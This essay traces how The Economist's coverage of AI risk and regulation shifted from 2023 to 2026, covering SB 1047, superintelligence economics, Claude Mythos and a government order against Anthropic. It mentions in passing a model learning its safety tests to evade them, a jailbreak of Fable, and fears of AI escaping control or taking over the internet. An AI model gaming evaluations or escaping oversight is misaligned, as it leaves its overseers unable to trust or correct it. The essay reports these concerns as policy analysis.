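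Evidence of danger may also be hard to recognise. The science article reported that OpenAI had asked an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, to test GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour before release. But Sam Bowman, a researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, cautioned that a model might learn the patterns of its tests and get round them. Good results could then reassure people about a model that was still dangerous.

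*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the research group fast.ai, made a serious case against early regulation. It argued that people would not truly understand the effects of advanced AI until they had created it, and that hasty rules could be "a cure which is worse than the disease". It favoured regulating particular applications, where the harm is real and a court can find somebody liable, and requiring disclosure about models. Strict rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead, since they can best afford to comply. In May 2023 The Economist ran a business article headlined "Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape". Carmona (2023), summarising the article, describes safety as a point on which the interests of governments and technology firms might coincide. Small competitors had a lot to lose, since researchers had recently adapted a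 model from Meta for about $600 and got results close to ChatGPT's on some tasks.

The European Union's AI Act supports arguments both for waiting to regulate and for starting early. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the early draft missed the technology that mattered most, so legislators later had to add provisions for general-purpose models. But the Act was still awaiting final approval in early 2024. If a government waits for evidence and then takes three years to legislate, its rules will arrive three years after the evidence does.

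Starting with modest regulation and tightening it later suits harms that build up in public view, such as fraud, biased decisions or lost jobs. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans similarly proposed small-scale experiments that would reveal harms while people could still limit them. Gradual tightening suits Bostrom's case badly, because he expected little chance to learn from failure. A six-month pause would not have solved that problem either, unless it had produced very good safety rules.

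The newspaper's approach also requires someone to decide in advance what counts as evidence. If expert opinion counts, there was already a fair amount in April 2023, and there is more now. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and that Hinton had estimated the risk from AI at 10% to 20%. If such estimates don't count, governments need people who can examine the models themselves, which makes the proposal for public research bodies the most important part of the leader.

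In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and announced a new institute. According to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, the institute would test the most capable models before and after release for dangers ranging from bias to a complete loss of human control. Most of the big American AI companies signed an agreement to let governments test their models before release. The agreement was not binding, so it was only as dependable as the companies' management. Altman attended the summit. On 17 November OpenAI's board abruptly dismissed him, as CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) recounts. He was back in charge within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

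## Competition between labs, national security and regulation, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 The Economist recommended modest rules for AI, which governments could tighten as they learned more. But in August 2024 it opposed a bill to regulate AI.

### California's safety bill and open models

SB 1047, a California bill, would have made AI companies assess their projects for the risk of nuclear or chemical war or other catastrophes and build in an off switch, according to Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* Companies would also have had to write safety plans and give employees a way to report dangers. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted the federal government to make the rules instead. Anthropic told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs, and Musk thought the state should probably pass it. The legislature passed the bill in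 late August, but Newsom, who remarked that it "had created its own weather system", vetoed it, according to *California’s AI Act Vetoed*.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the bill, collected the reactions in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* (2024). He called The Economist's editorial "quite bad". By his account, it described belief in the possibility of catastrophic harm as "quasi-religious" without argument, and on that basis dismissed the bill in favour of rules on everyday harms. The Los Angeles Times endorsed the bill because it did not expect the federal government to act. Mowshowitz complained that neither newspaper had considered what the bill contained.

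A reader who commented on his post could not reconcile the editorial with the newspaper's own reporting. The Economist had published a sympathetic interview with Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who had dismissed Altman. It had covered research into the inner workings of AI models in more depth than any other mainstream publication that the reader knew of, and had printed surveys in which many experts took the danger seriously. The reader suspected that someone senior had changed their mind. A more mundane explanation is that The Economist publishes in a single voice but has many writers, and one of the less worried ones wrote this editorial.

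Some respected figures shared the newspaper's view. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, thought the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated", because people were confusing sounding intelligent with real intelligence. Cross had made much the same objection in 2020. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has complained about quasi-religious talk of AI risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalls that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. The manner of those campaigners is no evidence either way on whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, and Amodei adds that many people had been thinking soberly about the risks for years.

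A preference for rules on everyday harms fit the newspaper's 2023 position that governments should have evidence of danger before doing anything drastic. But testing models for catastrophic risks is the obvious way to gather that evidence, so SB 1047 was arguably quite close to the modest first step the newspaper had asked for. OpenAI's objection that one state should not make rules for a national industry was a better reason to oppose the bill.

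The newspaper also seems to have favoured open models, which anyone may download and alter. News Minimalist's *Open-source AI models promote innovation and collaboration despite concerns over risks* summarises an Economist article that credited openness with much of the field's progress. Google and Meta, for instance, had published the techniques that other developers built on. The Economist also published outside contributors on both sides. *Open- or Closed-source for AI?*, a post on a programmers' forum, lists a piece by two entrepreneurs who wanted to keep the code open and another by a legal scholar who thought some models should not be freely available.

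Openly released AI models fit The Economist's support for competition. But once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it, as a company could if the model ran only on its own computers. This drawback became more important as models improved.

### The economics of superintelligence

By the summer of 2025 the newspaper was taking the boldest forecasts more seriously. Its issue of 26 July carried three articles on the economics of superintelligence. The leader, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes, discussed the claim by Silicon Valley's bosses that AI would soon outdo the average person at every kind of mental work. It argued that even readers who did not put "high odds" on this should consider it, because the economic effects would rival any in history if it came true.

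The Economist reasoned this way about climate change in 2009, and the same reasoning supports precautions against an AI catastrophe. Eleven months earlier, the newspaper had dismissed such precautions.

A longer article in the issue examined what would happen if AI made economic growth explode. Believers expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform most people at most desk jobs, to soon lift annual growth to 20-30%. Even at 20%, an economy would become six times as large in a decade. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, expected AI to add no more than 1% to American output over the same period, because he thought firms would automate less than 5% of tasks. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University took a position between them. He told the newspaper that the stronger AI becomes, the more it is held back by weaknesses elsewhere, including energy,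 regulation, data and human stupidity.

The Economist's article had reported a belief in Silicon Valley that "you had better be rich when the explosion occurs". *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*, a response on the political blog Outside the Beltway, predicted that AI would make most knowledge workers superfluous and therefore destitute. The blogger concluded that AI would probably be great for the economy "but not for most of the people in it".

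Others thought the discussion was premature. Wladawsky-Berger discusses The Economist's articles alongside a Wall Street Journal column by Christopher Mims, which denied that superintelligence was near. Mims relied on tests by six Apple researchers of models that work through a problem in steps before answering. These models did better than ordinary language models on problems of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely on the hardest ones.

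The Economist wrote that markets were nowhere near pricing in explosive growth, but that for most of a decade AI had passed its benchmarks sooner than forecasters expected. If economists were as far behind as those forecasters had been, it wrote, investors were "in for a big surprise". The newspaper had published some poor forecasts itself, in Cross's report, and had evidently learned from them. In early 2026 investors took $2trn off the value of software companies in ten weeks as they realised how much of the work AI agents could do. The fall in share prices was a surprise, though it was not the explosive growth the newspaper had discussed.

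### Why no lab slows down alone

An economy that grows by a fifth every year would give companies an obvious reason to race to develop AI, but it is harder to explain why people who think the technology might kill everyone would join them.

They usually answer that they are caught in a competitive trap. If a careful lab stops work, its rivals carry on, and the dangerous system arrives about as soon as it would have anyway, but is built by a less careful company. The careful lab also loses its revenue and its influence over the rules. Every lab that reasons like this keeps going, even if all of them would rather slow down together. The way out is an agreement that each company can check and somebody can enforce.

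Anthropic took this position in June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that the company thought the world might benefit from a slowdown if Anthropic's global peers agreed to it and someone could enforce it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of the main Western labs had asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

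James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster economic growth, accepts in *FP Week in Review 43* that the companies face a collective action problem and doubts they will act unless government leads. He also passes on a warning that the public will hear complaints about competitive pressure as "we don't want to stop making money". That suspicion is fair, because each lab's argument depends on its being more careful than its rivals, which can't be true of all of them.

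### Claude Mythos and the leader of 16 April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the general public. Mythos was extremely good at finding serious security flaws in the operating systems and browsers that most computers use. Such flaws are dangerous until somebody repairs them, and a model that can find them is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic at first gave access to just over 40 organisations so that defenders could start repairs early. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that no regulator forced the company to do this, and that others might not do the same.

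The Economist responded nine days later with the leader "America wakes up to AI's dangerous power", which came first in its issue of 18 April (The Economist, 2026). Political Wire's *America Wakes Up to AI’s Dangerous Power* (2026) reprints three short passages that contain the core of the argument. The newspaper called the Mythos announcement "the watershed". It wrote that the model would, in the wrong hands, threaten critical infrastructure from banks to hospitals, and that AI models increasingly posed other risks, including biosecurity hazards and industrial-scale scams. It said that members of the Trump administration who had worried more about overregulation were now unnerved, and that American voters increasingly resented AI, which was becoming a "political lightning-rod". It concluded that a laissez-faire approach was "no longer politically tenable or strategically wise".

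The two parts of that conclusion need separate support. Voters' resentment may force a government to act, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous. Much of it concerned jobs, a worry that new rules on software flaws would not address. Seven in ten Americans thought AI would make it harder to find work, according to a blurb for the newspaper on *The Economist Abo*, a page from the German subscription seller Presseplus.

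The national-security case is much stronger, and a pro-market newspaper could make it without giving up its principles. If a hospital loses its records to a hacker using an AI model, the hospital had no part in the sale of that model, and the company that sold it does not normally pay for the damage. Markets handle such costs badly, which is also the usual argument for the carbon price that the newspaper had supported since 1987. Competition makes the problem worse, because a lab that holds back a profitable model may lose customers to one that does not.

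Mythos also provided the evidence of danger that the newspaper had asked for in 2023, early enough for people to start repairing the flaws. That was partly luck, because the warning came from the company that had built the model rather than from public bodies, which the newspaper had wanted to study AI safety. The next company to build such a model could choose to say nothing about it. Axios cites a Stanford index in which AI developers' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and adds that the federal government required no transparency.

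The leader clearly rejected the existing policy, but accounts of the leader give its reasons in more detail than its remedies. Political Wire quotes no specific proposals, and neither does *America Wakes Up to AI's Dangerous Power*, a summary by the Michael Dukakis Institute. The institute, an advocacy group, welcomed the piece as support for its own campaign for what it calls a "Trust Infrastructure" for AI.

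Some free-marketeers disagreed with that shift. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, accepted that Mythos had changed the political debate but denied that it had changed the right answer. He thought it no longer mattered for policy whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. Critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or presenting its products as so capable that they were dangerous, and calling a model too dangerous to sell is certainly good advertising. But people outside Anthropic were alarmed too. Political Wire paired the leader with a Financial Times report that senior international financial officials feared the latest models could expose weaknesses in banks' defences.

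Others thought the government had acted in the wrong way. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House intervened over the deployment of Mythos without specific legal authority or a fixed threshold for intervening. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but this would have worsened its relationship with the administration. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Transformer also opposed leaving such decisions to companies alone, and blamed the absence of proper regulation, which researchers had been proposing for years.

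On 9 May The Economist ran an article headlined "The world must stop AI from empowering bioterrorists", which appears third in the issue's contents, among what look like the leaders. According to the reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post, the newspaper's 2024 editorial on SB 1047 had brushed aside the prospect of AI helping terrorists. The reader had objected that nobody could be so sure what models would do in three years' time. The newspaper changed its mind in less than two years. The California bill would have required an assessment of such catastrophic risks.

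### The June order against Anthropic

In June the American government went well beyond a request and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5, for people who were not "US persons", according to The Spectator's *AI race*. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* reports that the White House imposed the order through export controls at 5:23pm on a Friday, and that this shut the models down.

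The government's stated reason was a jailbreak of Fable, a way of getting the model past its safeguards. Officials, who had learned of it from Amazon, phoned Amodei. He tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down, and they complained that he was not taking the matter seriously enough. Anthropic's people flew to Washington and met the administration on the Monday.

The Economist's leader of 18 June, "AI has granted America vast new power", came first in that week's issue. Two weeks later the newspaper ran "America should not imprison frontier AI" near the front. These headlines show its direction more clearly than its reasoning. In April it had wanted the government to do more about dangerous models, but by July it objected to the government restricting access to them.

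The two views are consistent. Under a law with published thresholds, every company can see what it must do, and a court can enforce the law or strike it down. An order issued on a Friday evening, after a disagreement on the telephone, gives officials power over one company and offers the others little guidance. As a supporter of free trade, The Economist would in any case be reluctant to see foreign customers cut off. The Spectator thought Trump was now treating AI "like a nuclear bomb". The Economist had made a similar comparison in 2023, but it had agreements between countries in mind, whereas Trump was acting alone, largely to decide who could have the technology.

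### Who controls the machines

The Economist's emphasis had changed considerably since it reviewed Bostrom, who feared a machine that nobody could switch off. Its leader of April 2026 was about people who might misuse a machine, and its headlines that summer were mostly about governments and voters. It opened with "The AI backlash is only getting started" on 27 June and "Why AI is a risk to Communist China" on 8 August, when it also warned that governments were making "a dangerous bet on the AI boom". One exception was the lead of 22 August, "Could AIs become conscious?", a question that The Economist had treated as remote in a 2015 briefing.

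There were good reasons for the move. Hackers were already a threat, while a superintelligence that resists control did not yet exist. The June order also showed how quickly control over a model could become a political weapon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* raises concerns about the companies too. It argues that leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, and that a lab with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or wield political influence. The council wanted a predictable balance of power between AI firms and the state but did not see one.

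But a dispute over who controls AI assumes that someone can control it. Export controls keep a model away from foreigners but don't stop it from escaping its American owner. In September 2026 the people building the models were worried about such an escape. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

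The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* (2026) describes what followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, there was a 70% risk that AI would kill everyone. Amodei said that within a year a swarm of AI bots might be able to take over the entire internet, and called for the industry to slow down together. Altman and Musk quickly agreed.

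Three of the rivals had said publicly that they wanted to get out of the competitive trap, but they still needed someone to enforce an agreement, and Washington was divided. House Democrats wanted to cancel a recess to pass AI regulations. John Kennedy, a Republican senator, proposed that every company build a "kill switch" into its models, two years after Newsom had vetoed a bill that included an off switch. But Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, said that industries could regulate themselves and that hasty rules would mean losing the race to China. Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said that "whoever wins with AI wins".

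Trump reasoned about China much as each lab reasons about its rivals. A government that believes AI has given it vast new power has a strong motive to keep the technology from foreigners but very little reason to slow its development.
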